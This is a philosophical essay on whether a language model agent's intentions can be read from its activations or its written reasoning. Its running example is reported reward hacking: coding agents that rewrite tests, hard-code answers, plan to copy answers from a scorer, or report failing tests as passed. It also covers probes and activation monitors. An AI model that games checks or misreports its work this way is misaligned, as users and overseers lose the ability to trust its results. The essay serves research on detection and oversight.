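# Can Intent Be Attributed to a Language Model Agent's Internal States?

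## What it means to ask whether a language model agent intends something

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language model agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. Some of the model's outputs trigger actions, such as running code or sending email, and the results come back to it as new input. Agents now work for long stretches with nobody watching each step, so the people who build and study them want to know what an agent intends to do before it does it. Some researchers hope to learn this from the numbers the model computes as it works, or from the reasoning it writes down. They are assuming that agents have intentions, and that these are states inside the model that a detector could distinguish from whatever merely accompanies them.

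### An agent that edits the tests

Programmers check software with tests, short pieces of code that run a program and report an error if it gives the wrong result. They often ask a coding agent to change a program until its failing tests pass. Sometimes the agent changes the tests instead. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) put agents in a setting where they could easily edit the test files or write the expected answers straight into the program, and saw explicit cheating by two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

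*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks that make such cheating easy to catch. It takes ordinary programming tasks and alters their tests to contradict the written description of what the program should do. An agent cannot pass these tests honestly, so one that passes has broken the rules. One task came from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The altered test required two things to be different when they are in fact the same. The instructions forbade changing the tests and told the agent to stop if it found a flawed one. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, reversed the check so that it required the two things to be the same, and added a comment explaining that Python classes work that way.

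It is unclear whether the agent meant to cheat. The test really was wrong, and the agent's comment gave a sensible reason for thinking so. The edit could be a repair by an agent that had lost track of one rule, or an attempt to get the pass, presented as a correction. The changed file looks the same either way. Other cases are harder to interpret charitably. GPT-5, facing a test that required one value to equal two different strings, wrote code that counts as equal to any string, with a comment that this was to satisfy the tests. When another agent defended behaviour that contradicted its task as "backward compatibility", Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had crafted the excuse or misunderstood the task.

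After an agent has changed the code, an auditor can treat the change as the main evidence of intent and the agent's remarks as secondary. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, counts remarks like "let me just make the test pass" as evidence of intent, but "supporting only, never primary". Before the edit, an auditor has only what the agent has written so far and the model's internal states. What in this evidence could reveal the coming edit depends on what one takes an intention to be.

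### Three uses of one word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) begins with three things the word covers. The first is intention for the future, as when someone intends to finish an article by the end of the month. The second is the intention with which someone acts, as when she types in order to write the opening sentence. The third is acting intentionally, which here means only that she is typing on purpose and not leaning on the keyboard by accident.

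Suppose an agent writes, after two failed repairs, that it will change the test if a third one fails. If it has intentions at all, it now has an intention for the future, though it has not yet changed anything. When it later rewrites the check, the intention with which it does so may be to get a pass or to correct an error, and the kind and unkind readers disagree about which. They can still agree that it edited the test intentionally. A careless search-and-replace that happened to hit the test file would have been unintentional, but the scikit-learn edit, with its explanatory comment, looks nothing like that. So an agent can change a test on purpose without intending to cheat.

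To give advance warning, a detector must find an intention for the future, and philosophers have argued over whether such an intention is a state. Donald Davidson at first held that stating the intention with which someone acts only redescribes the action, by pointing to something the person wants and a belief that the action serves it. He came to see that this leaves out people who intend things they have taken no steps towards, such as reviewing a book they have yet to open. Philosophers inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe still resist the conclusion that there must be a separate mental state in such cases. Some of them think that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, however little has happened so far. Davidson's later view gives a detector something to look for in an agent that has not yet taken any steps, but it is much less clear what the detector would look for on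 the view inspired by Anscombe.

"Intentionality" is easily confused with intention. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) uses "intentionality" to mean being about something, which is as true of beliefs and perceptions as it is of intentions. Something inside a model could be about a test even if the model has no intention regarding the test.

### Side effects, wants and beliefs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* contrasts two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that just as many civilians will die. Only the terror bomber intends the deaths. The tactical bomber foresees them as a side effect but does not act in order to bring them about. If the civilians survived, only the terror bomber's plan would have gone wrong.

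An agent might edit a test and foresee that the user will then believe the program works. If the agent aims only to make the test pass, the user's false belief is a side effect and the agent did not intend to deceive anyone, though the user is misled either way. But the line between means and side effects can be very hard to draw. In what philosophers call the "problem of closeness", some harms are so close to the chosen means that nobody has found a clear, principled way to say whether the person intends them. Reporting a pass on a test that one has just rewritten is about as close to misleading the user as a means can be. The word "intentionally" is even looser than "intends". A man whose job is to pump water into a house, and who keeps pumping after learning that the water is poisoned, arguably poisons the household intentionally, although he does not intend the harm.

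People are also more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they think the result is bad, as Joshua Knobe's experiments found. This tendency could bias the labels used to train or test detectors. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, which evaluates AI models, describes a monitor that prompted a second model to estimate how likely it was that an agent "was intentionally cheating (as opposed to accidentally)". A human or model making that estimate may be rating how bad the act looks as well as whether it was intentional.

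Intending also differs from wanting. People can intend to exercise without wanting to, and they want many things they never try to get. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adopts a definition of intent as "choice with commitment", where commitment means that the agent has settled what to do, rules out competing options and resists reconsidering. An agent could be inclined both to get the passing grade and to obey the rules, and neither inclination would yet be an intention.

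Belief is harder to separate from intention. A forgetful man can intend to post his bills while doubting that he will, and a walker on a rough path can expect to trip without intending to. Some philosophers hold that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it, but they don't claim that every such belief is an intention. Language models learn by predicting text, so a state inside one that stands for "the test is about to change" might be a forecast of how similar transcripts usually continue, rather than a decision. The training history alone doesn't show that the state is only a forecast. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that a model only predicts text because it learned by predicting text. Still, anyone who finds such a state has to show that it is more than a forecast before calling it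 an intention.

Intending to do something doesn't require succeeding at it, either. METR saw agents try to read answer files that did not exist. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *HACKTRACE* that this matters in practice. They trained detectors on coding runs in which a shortcut had worked, and on test-editing tasks most of these detectors then rated attempted shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work. Detectors trained on attempts, whether or not they succeeded, recognised attempts well. But even these labels were based on the finished files, so they record what an agent tried to do, as far as its code shows, but not why.

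### What there is to look at inside a model

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them based on the surrounding text. The lists at each layer are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An agent acts only by producing tokens in this way. A tool call, such as the command that edits a file, is a string of tokens in an agreed format, which the software recognises and carries out.

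Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that the model produces before its answer or action. It helps models solve problems they could not solve by answering directly. But Millière and Buckner point to evidence that the logical soundness of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right, so it would be rash to treat the text as a record of what caused the agent's answer or action.

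A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. Millière and Buckner explain the method with grammar. Researchers run a model on sentences with singular and plural subjects, train the probe to tell the two apart from the activations at some layer, and test it on new sentences. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about number, but the model may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers erase that information from the activations, leave as much else as possible unchanged, and see whether the model begins to get its verbs wrong. Experiments of this kind have impaired models' verb agreement, which is good evidence that the models were relying on the erased information.

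Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, applied these ideas to agents that edit tests. They had the model Qwen3.6-27B write short stories about everyday tasks, from tuning a piano to merging code, going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating. They used the average difference in activations between the two sets of stories to define a direction called "task badness", then measured how far the model's activations lay along it during tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. In runs where the agent eventually tampered with the tests, task badness rose over the ten turns before the first edit, and these runs diverged from the others about five turns before it. On one task, subtracting the direction from the activations cut cheating from 97% of runs to 39%. They subtracted about ten times the natural rise, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the state can drive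 cheating than of how much cheating it ordinarily explains.

Something inside the model changed before the edit, and reversing that change made the edit less likely. It looks more like a recognition that things are going wrong than an intention to edit the test. The direction favours words like "attempt" and "unable", and nothing in it singles out tampering. Of the runs that never cheated, 73% at some point reached the level at which the others cheated. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted a moderate amount of the direction, the agent still saw that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but kept trying honest repairs for longer. When they subtracted twice as much, cheating stopped altogether, but in 13 of 20 runs the agent now reported failed tests as passed. An intervention can evidently remove a bad action without removing a bad aim. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the same state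 marked failing runs but did not separate cheating from honest failure. In its written reasoning during one unaltered run, the Qwen agent wrote "I think the test has a typo."

### Before what?

"Before it acts" can mean before the next token, before the next tool call, or before a long task begins, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

The model has to compute activations before it can produce a token, so a monitor that reads them always gets its information slightly before the token appears. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) presents this as the main advantage over monitors that judge finished text, since a warning can come before the user sees anything. A lead of one token is enough to block an output, but it is very little evidence of planning.

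A tool call takes longer, because an agent may write hundreds of tokens of code before anything runs. A monitor could raise the alarm while the code is still incomplete. Jiang and colleagues tested their detector on partial turns. Three-quarters of the way through the agent's final turn, it scored a shortcut above honest work on the same problem about 95% of the time. The agent may already have written the offending lines by then, and Jiang and colleagues state that their results do not establish detection before the action. But the tests had not yet run, which is what matters to someone who wants to stop the agent. A philosopher asking when the matter was settled would need to know when the tampering began, which they did not measure.

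An intention is hardest to sustain over a long task. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and that the text the model must take in grows as the conversation goes on. Between calls, the model generally carries forward only that text and numbers already computed from it. An aim it had at the start must therefore appear somewhere in the text, or the model must arrive at it again each time. The text can also outgrow the model's limit. The Qwen runs suggest that test-editing is often not an aim held from the start. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues saw a build-up as failures accumulated, so there might have been no intention for a detector to find in the first turn.

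### The user's intent and the model's own

Software researchers often mean the user's intent when they write "intent". *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of large programming tasks, treats an agent as cheating when its code passes the tests "without satisfying the developer's true intent". A model can represent what the user wants perfectly well and do something else. METR gave OpenAI's model o3 a programming task on which it planned to lift the answer from the scoring system, then asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. Yet on one task, adding an instruction not to cheat hardly changed how often it planned to. (On some other tasks o3 reliably judged that its cheating was what the user wanted.)

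METR takes o3's answer to rule out the old excuse that the system did not understand what people were asking for, and that seems right. But the answer does not show what o3 intended when it made the plan. It came afterwards, and it shows that o3 could recognise the conflict when asked about it. Even a probe that detected the same recognition during planning would have shown only that o3 knew what someone else intended, and an agent that refused to cheat because it saw the conflict would know that too.

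Sometimes it is unclear whose intent sets the standard. To collect enough examples of shortcuts, Jiang and colleagues told their test-editing agent to make the tests pass "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY" and allowed it to edit the tests. They classified behavior as a shortcut because it departed from the task designer's goal of a working program, even though the agent was following the prompt as worded.

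### Where the views part

There are three broad views of what an intention is. The first is that an intention is an internal state that settles what the agent will do and guides it in doing so, which makes a model's activations a reasonable place to look for one. The second is that an intention is a pattern in what the agent does, so an agent has whatever intentions make the best sense of its behaviour, whatever its internal structure. The third is that the intentions belong to a character whose words the model produces, such as the helpful assistant, or to no one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is on the sceptical side of this third view, and finds no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or agency that people ascribe to them.

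A result from *ImpossibleBench* can have a different interpretation under each of these views. On one set of impossible tasks, stricter wording of the instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. Someone looking for an inner state will ask whether the agent intended to cheat before it met the failing test, or formed the intention only when the wording left room for it. If intentions are patterns in behavior, the sensitivity to wording is part of the pattern. If they belong to a character, the stricter prompt may have elicited a more scrupulous one.

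The views also differ on the evidence. They differ on whether anything inside a model must settle what the agent will do before it acts, and on what a probe has detected when its score rises just before the agent edits a test. They also differ on how much weight to give an agent's written plan and its reports about its own aims. If an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and starts working for whoever wrote them, its actions are still its own, but the views differ on whether the intention is too.

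## The view that an intention is an internal state with a particular role

### Intending without doing anything yet

The main reason to think that an intention is a state of the person is that people can intend to do things they never start. Davidson (1978), in *Intending*, describes a man who intends to build a squirrel house but may never take any step towards it. He has the intention even if he never acts, so it cannot be a feature of an action. This kind of case changed Davidson's mind. Once he accepted that such a man is in a state of intending, he saw no reason to deny that people are in the same state while they act. Almost every action takes time, and someone who has nailed one plank intends to do the rest of the job in much the same way as this man intends to build the whole squirrel house.

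Philosophers inspired by Anscombe can reply that the man is already on his way to building it, if only just. This kind of reply is hard to believe in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who intends to read a book tonight if there is nothing on the radio, and it is hard to say what this person is now on the way to doing. An agent that writes that it will change a test if a third repair fails would have the same kind of conditional intention, if it has any. Mistakes are also a problem for the reply. Someone who means to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn is no longer walking the shortest route but still intends to, which is easy to explain if the intention is something in the walker.

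According to *Davidson on Pure Intending* (2022), Davidson did not take intending to be a state with a characteristic feel. If he was right, researchers can look for intentions in a language model without first determining whether the model is conscious.

Fewer people accept Davidson's claim that the state is an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. Michael Bratman, another philosopher of action, pointed out that people can choose between options they know to be equally good. The usual example is a donkey halfway between two identical bales of hay. If intending to go left means judging that left is better, the donkey can never reasonably choose. If it only means judging that left is no worse, the donkey could intend to go left and also intend to go right. Many smokers also conclude that they ought to quit and then decide to carry on, so deciding seems to involve something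 beyond ranking the options.

### What an intention does once someone has it

In a 1987 book, Bratman described intention by its role in thought and action. An intention commits a person to act, which even the strongest desire need not do. Once a person has an intention, they also need to work out how to carry it out.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the theory into a design for a machine. Thinking takes time, and the world can change while an agent is still thinking, so the design uses plans to spare the agent from weighing everything at every moment. An agent that plans to attend a meeting can ignore options that would keep it away, work out how to get there, and arrange the rest of its day on the assumption that it will attend.

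Plans can start out incomplete. An agent may decide to buy a book without deciding how to pay for it. A plan to spend all its cash at lunch would conflict with a plan to pay for the book in cash, but not with a plan merely to buy the book. The agent does need to have decided how to pay by the time it reaches the till.

In the design, the agent's adopted plans are stored separately from its beliefs and desires. One process looks at unfinished plans and proposes ways of completing them. Another proposes options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings. A filter removes options incompatible with existing plans, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. Whatever it chooses goes into the store. An override lets sufficiently important options past the filter and has the agent reconsider the existing plan. If the override is too sensitive, the plans no longer save any effort, and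 if it is not sensitive enough, the agent misses things that should change its mind.

Detecting intentions in this machine would be easy, because a detector could read the store. Nobody built such a store into a language model. If a model has anything similar, training produced it, and researchers have to recognise it by what it does. Defining intention by its role is most useful here, because the definition applies whether neurons or lists of numbers play that role.

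### Five marks to look for

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has searched the research on language models for states with this kind of role. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast episode *Iwan Williams*, he describes five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, but he does not offer them as an agreed definition.

The first is directive function. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge when there is none is wrong and should give up the belief. But an empty fridge doesn't make an intention to put beer in it mistaken, because fulfilling the intention means changing what is in the fridge.

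Intentions also vary in timing and detail. A person can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in their sixties. A dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, while someone who intends to get a well-paying job has left open which job, when, and what counts as well-paying.

The fourth mark is commitment. A person can want both to eat chocolate cake and to lose weight, but someone who intends to eat the cake has chosen between them. Intentions should therefore be consistent with each other, but desires need not be. For example, a person should not intend both to meet a friend for lunch in town and to be out of town all day.

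The last mark is planning. Someone who intends to go on holiday next summer has to pick a place and buy tickets at some point, and has reason to turn down anything that would clash with the trip. Williams takes much of his account of commitment and planning from Bratman. He notes that the marks depend on one another. An abstract intention needs planning to fill in its details, and there is little point in planning the details of something one has not committed to.

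### Vectors that set a task

Williams's first candidate comes from research on how models pick up a task from examples. If a prompt reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a capable model will continue with "down", although the prompt doesn't mention opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for what inside the model carries information about the task from the examples to the answer.

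They studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran a model on many prompts containing pairs of opposites and averaged each head's output at the point where the model was about to answer. Then they scrambled the pairs so that the examples no longer demonstrated any task. They ran the model on the scrambled prompts, replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the original prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. This is a form of causal mediation analysis, which tests how much of an effect passes through a particular component. Only a few heads made much difference. Adding up the average outputs of those heads gives a single list of numbers, the function vector for opposites. Other tasks, such as translating English into Spanish or naming a country's capital, have their own function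 vectors.

The test is to insert the vector into a prompt with no examples. In a case Williams describes, the model receives just the word "common" and, with the vector for opposites added to its activations, answers "rare". The vectors also work in ordinary prose very unlike the lists from which Todd and colleagues extracted them, and the effects are strong in the model's middle layers. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that a vector often contains information about the range of possible answers, but that this information alone is not enough to reconstruct it, so the vector for capitals is more than a tendency to name cities.

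A state that stands for a task looks something like an intention. It is active before the model performs the task, and inserting it makes the model perform the task. It is also fairly abstract, since it isn't tied to any particular pair of words.

Later work has found limits to that abstraction. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions, and found the two nearly at right angles, meaning that they share almost nothing as directions. A person who intends to give opposites has the same intention whether or not the answers are listed as options. Opiełka and colleagues also found other vectors that represent concepts more stably across formats. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compares examples with written instructions.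 Vectors extracted from instructions also improved the model's performance, and the two kinds worked well together, but they seem to reflect partly overlapping mechanisms rather than one shared representation of the task. If this is also true of more complicated tasks, a detector built from one kind of prompt to find the plan "edit the test" could miss the same plan when it arose in another way.

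The experiments with function vectors did not test for planning, and they leave it unclear whether the vectors involve commitment. Todd and colleagues could, to some extent, add vectors together to produce a new, more complex task. If the combined tasks are compatible, this is not evidence against commitment. A better test would be to insert vectors for incompatible tasks, such as giving an opposite and giving a synonym, and see whether one blocks the other.

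### What makes a state directive

A state that changes what a model does when inserted is not necessarily directive, because beliefs change behaviour too. One example comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Goldstein and Levinstein use it as a case study in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). Probes identified from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers altered the activations so that a square read as white instead of black, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. The altered state changed the model's moves even though its role was to describe the board.

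Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates two principles for what a state represents. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. Under the use principle, it represents whatever it drives the system towards. A directive state has to satisfy the use principle. The vector for opposites does, because it represents giving opposites and drives the model towards giving them. The state for a white piece on a square fails this test because it does not drive the model to put a white piece there. The "task badness" direction in the Qwen model also fails, because it can drive cheating without representing it.

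Even a state that causes exactly what it represents may cause it in the wrong way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who intends to shake as a signal to an accomplice. The intention makes this person so nervous that they shake, but they do not shake intentionally. An intention has to guide the action as well as cause it. An agent guided by an intention should adjust to obstacles. If it intends to change a test and finds the file locked, for example, it should look for another way to change the test. An experiment that inserts a state and counts how often one particular edit follows would not show whether the state guides the agent in this way.

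Williams raises two more difficulties. One is that function vectors may be active while a model is still processing the prompt, before there is any output for them to direct. They may have a descriptive role at that point and a directive one later. So a state about editing tests that becomes active while an agent is reading a file might only represent what the file is about.

The other concerns what "function" means. In the thin sense, a state's function is what it causes. In the rich sense, it is what the state is supposed to do, as hearts are supposed to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. In the first stage of training, a language model predicts existing text rather than writing its own. A state that later steers its writing might have arisen only because it helped with prediction, in which case steering would be a side benefit and not the state's function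 in the rich sense. Training that rewards a model for text it has produced could select for steering directly. Williams therefore allows that some models might have directive states in the rich sense and others only in the thin one.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to ignore training history and look at what people use the system for. A part of the system then has a function if it contributes to that use, whether or not anyone knows about the part. For example, the minerals in Roman concrete arguably had the function of forming tiny plates that resist fracture in seawater, because the Romans wanted durable concrete, even though they knew nothing of the plates. This seems a good way to explain why a chatbot's internal states are about the world when people use it to answer questions about the world. It works badly for the cases that worry people about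 agents. A state that makes an agent tamper with tests contributes nothing to what users want from the agent, so on this account it would seem not to have the function of producing tampering, however reliably it did so. The thin sense would be more useful for detecting such a state.

### Why commitment is the weak point

Williams's second candidate is what researchers at Anthropic call an output feature, a representation inside a model that promotes a particular output. Most features that researchers identify respond to something in the input instead. In the Anthropic researchers' experiment on rhyming verse, features for possible last words of a line were active before the model began the line. Williams considers this fairly strong evidence of planning because the features also influence the words leading up to the last one.

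Williams finds much weaker evidence of commitment. Several candidate endings were active at once, and all of them seemed to influence the words that followed. Because the software samples each word, the same model might usually end the couplet on one word but occasionally on another. Williams concludes that the features bias the outcome but don't settle it. He allows that some other state in the model might settle it, but suspects that the problem is more general, because these models always have many features active at once and a bias is enough for most of their tasks.

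The sampling may matter less than it seems. If the software always took the most probable word, the model would end on the same word every time, but the rival features would still have been active up to that point, so the repeated result would not show that the model had already settled on that word. Whichever word the software picks, everything the model writes afterwards has to fit it. An agent that writes down a plan is in a similar position on a larger scale, and the written plan may be part of what settles what the agent will do. If so, the intention could still have the role that Bratman described, but a probe that looked for it only in activations would miss part of it.

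Williams's verdict is mixed. Function vectors and output features both show some range in time and abstraction, though its extent is unclear. Both also have something like a directive function, subject to the doubts about timing and training. The abstract of his paper, on the PhilPeople page *Iwan Williams*, describes the representations as "intention-like in many— perhaps surprising—respects" but different from human intentions in important ways.

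### Desires, plans and how to read them

Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar position from a broader starting point, five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation. The internal state must carry information about the world, help cause behaviour, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. For instance, Othello-GPT played just as well in a quarter of the game that its training data had left out, which is hard to explain by memorisation.

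Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about desires and plans. On the view that mental states are internal representations, a representation counts as a belief or desire only if it plays the right part in producing behaviour. Small changes in wording can change what a model does, and a state that guides behaviour under only some wordings is a poor candidate for a goal. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, so that one wants to write poetry and another wants to win at chess. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied outputs. The first reply suits a detector that monitors a single task, but it would be less help to someone who wanted to test a model in advance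 and rely on the result.

The evidence on plans has changed quickly. Millière and Buckner wrote in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) that language models probably lacked the kind of sustained, nested intentions a professor has when lecturing, where the aim of teaching the students includes smaller ones such as explaining one objection. Coding agents now break jobs into smaller goals, work across many files, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein call this striking new evidence but still think the question is open. They give three reasons for caution: users set the agents' goals, the agents start each session without memories, and their behaviour may reflect a patchwork of influences from training and prompts instead of a coherent set of desires.

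The first two reasons do not seem to count against intentions as Bratman understands them. An employee who takes on a task from a manager can intend to finish it, and an intention only has to last as long as the task. The patchwork is a bigger problem, because consistency and stability are a large part of commitment. Still, Goldstein and Levinstein think the question will be easier to answer for those who take mental states to be internal. Researchers can inspect everything inside a language model, and they have barely begun to work out what its representations do.

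Chalmers wants systems that keep a "thought log", a running list of a model's attitudes. In his example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. Existing methods are better at finding which concepts are active, but that is not enough for safety, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system that represents "Don't kill humans". Even a whole proposition is ambiguous without the attitude, because a system might represent that a war has started as something it believes or something it wants.

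Probes also have the most trouble detecting the attitude. Researchers train a probe on examples for which they already know the answer, such as whether a square is black. To train one for goals, they would already need to know the model's goals, which is what they hoped to learn from the probe. Chalmers accordingly says that probing works for attitudes like belief but does not obviously extend to goals. Features that researchers find without labelled examples are also hard to identify as goals. One such feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model is being sycophantic, but someone can be sycophantic without having the aim, or even the concept, of sycophancy.

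Chalmers suggests working with "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind, to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds. A thermostat has a goal in this sense because it works to bring the room to 70 degrees. Generalized attitudes make the project easier to start, and they may be all that prediction requires. But a thermostat has directive function and very little else on Williams's list, so finding a generalized goal in an agent would not settle whether the agent has intentions.

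### Partly an intention, or only similar to one?

Williams suspects that whether these states are intentions may not have a simple yes or no answer. If intention is a cluster of features that come in degrees, a state can have some of them and lack others, and it may be more informative to say which ones it has.

That seems right for some of the marks. An animal that never looked more than five minutes ahead could still have intentions, and so could a person whose every intention was highly specific. A wider range makes an agent's intentions more like a human adult's, but it doesn't make them more truly intentions. Directive function and commitment, however, are necessary. Without directive function, a state about a future action is only a forecast. A directive state that doesn't settle anything is a desire. So counting how many of the five marks a state has doesn't measure how close it is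 to being an intention.

Bratman's theory allows for states that guide behaviour without full commitment. Suppose someone bids on two houses, hoping to get one, and knows that the bank will pay for only one. Bratman would say that this person intends to try for each house but does not intend to buy both, since intentions should be consistent with what one believes possible. He calls the attitude to buying each house a "guiding desire". The rival rhymes look rather like guiding desires. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* describes Bratman as treating consistency and the other requirements as part of what it is to be a plan. A person who breaks them can still have plans but has made a mistake. Nothing seems to have gone wrong when a model has several rhymes active at once.

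Other philosophers would count more states as intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hugh McCann's objection that Bratman has too many intention-like states. One could instead say that guiding desires are intentions, and that a good reason to pursue two things at once can outweigh the pressure to keep intentions consistent. Some philosophers also accept partial intentions, by analogy with partial beliefs. On that account, a model could literally have a partial intention to end on each of several words. But if "intention" is used this way, having an intention does not imply that the model has made up its mind.

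That inference matters a great deal for a detector. Bratman wrote in *Rational Planning Agency* that plans settle practical questions about the future, which is why knowing someone's plans is so useful for predicting what they will do. If a state only makes an agent more likely to edit a test, researchers can use it to estimate how likely the edit is, but not to conclude that the agent has decided to make it. To show that the agent has decided, they would need to find a state that suppresses the alternatives and persists both when the wording changes and when the agent finds another option that is only slightly better. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that matching internal features to intentions is too fragile a method to show this, and would start from behaviour instead.

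## The view that an intention is a pattern in what the agent does

For Friedman and Duede, the search for an intention starts with behaviour. Other philosophers make the stronger claim that an intention is a pattern in what someone does. On this view, an agent that edits a test intends to cheat if that makes the best sense of the edit and everything the agent does before and after it. A probe might give useful warning of an intention, but only the behaviour could settle whether the agent had it.

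### Asking "Why?"

In the full version of Anscombe's best-known example, a man at a pump is trying to kill the people in a house. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, lays out the example's structure. The man moves his arm up and down, which works the pump, which sends water to the house, which poisons the people inside. They belong to the government, so he is also bringing about a change of regime. Anscombe treats these as descriptions of one action, each wider than the last, and repeatedly asking "Why?" brings out their order. He is moving his arm to work the pump, and he is working the pump to get water to the house. Each answer tells us more fully what he is doing, so for Anscombe, to ask why he acts is also to ask what he is doing.

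Some answers do not state an intention, as when someone says he is going upstairs to fetch a camera that he knows is in the basement. The chain also ends somewhere. For example, the man at the pump hopes that a new regime will bring about utopia, but he has no idea how, so bringing about utopia is not part of what he is doing.

A coding agent's work has a similar order. The agent changes a line in order to make a test pass, and makes the test pass in order to finish the task. Its later actions can help decide whether the edit was innocent or deceptive. An agent that thought it was correcting a typo would have good reason to mention the change in its final report. If it leaves the change out and reports that all tests pass, the edit fits better as part of passing off a broken program as a working one. Anscombe expects the person acting to be able to answer the questions, but a language model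 will produce an answer to almost any question, so it is safer to look for the order in what the agent does.

Anscombe also argued that an intention cannot be something separate added to the movements, because then any intention could go with any activity. Someone chopping vegetables could be enlisting in the army, and the man at the pump could escape a murder charge by announcing that he had decided to intend only to earn his wages. Millgram does not find this persuasive as it stands. Philosophers like Bratman think that an intention directs the action, and a state that directs the chopping of vegetables has to fit the chopping quite closely. The argument therefore works against intentions as labels attached to actions afterwards, but not against states with the role Bratman describes. It still leaves the constraint that a claim about what an agent intends has to fit what the agent goes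 on to do, whether the claim comes from a probe or from the agent.

### The intentional stance

Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from the physics of its circuits or by working through its program, but it is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the position, and will choose a good move. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, called this taking the intentional stance. He held that if the stance predicts something's behaviour reliably and in many situations, that thing really does have beliefs and desires, whatever is inside it.

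The obvious objection to this view is that it attributes minds too readily, even to a thermostat, whose behavior can be predicted by supposing that it wants the room to be at 70 degrees. But this supposition adds nothing, because the rule "it turns the heating on below 70 degrees" predicts just as much. No comparably simple rule predicts the behavior of a coding agent that finds a file locked, looks for another copy, and edits that instead. Describing this agent as trying to change the file does help predict what it will do next.

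Because this view relies on prediction, it can also apply to intentions for the future. An agent that has so far only read the test file might already intend to edit it, if the best interpretation of its behaviour up to that point predicts the edit. But there may be very little behaviour to interpret so early on. Goldstein and Levinstein, in a passage that Friedman and Duede quote, say that behavioural evidence is much more limited for language models than for people, while researchers have perfect access to the models' internals. This seems to underrate the behavioural evidence. In an afternoon, researchers can put a language model in exactly the same situation a thousand times with no memory of the earlier occasions, or change one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a person.

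### Why internal features may be a fragile guide

Friedman and Duede object to a method that many researchers use, including Williams in his search for states with the marks of intention. The researchers list the features that philosophers associate with belief, desire or intention. They then look inside a model for a state with the features on one of the lists, and conclude that the state is an attitude of that kind. Friedman and Duede mainly worry that quite different attitudes can pass the same checks.

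They take an example from belief. People sometimes accept a claim without believing it, as a lawyer may treat a client as innocent for the length of a trial. Accepted claims guide behaviour, come up across many subjects and have to fit together, just as beliefs do. But a belief changes with the evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false is much too coarse to detect this difference. To find it, someone has to change the stakes or the evidence and see what the model does.

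Friedman and Duede's example for intention is the rhyming couplet, where Williams took the influence of rival endings as a sign that the model was not committed to any of them. They reply that people committed to a plan often let a fallback influence how they carry it out. A family set on a picnic may choose a park near a museum in case it rains, without being any less committed to the picnic.

This is a good reason not to treat the influence of a rival as proof that a model lacks commitment, but it's less convincing as an account of the couplet. The family goes to the museum only if it rains, but the language model may end on the other word even when nothing has gone wrong, because the software happened to sample it. Still, this reply to Friedman and Duede depends on what happens when the plan runs into trouble and when it doesn't, which is the kind of evidence they want researchers to collect.

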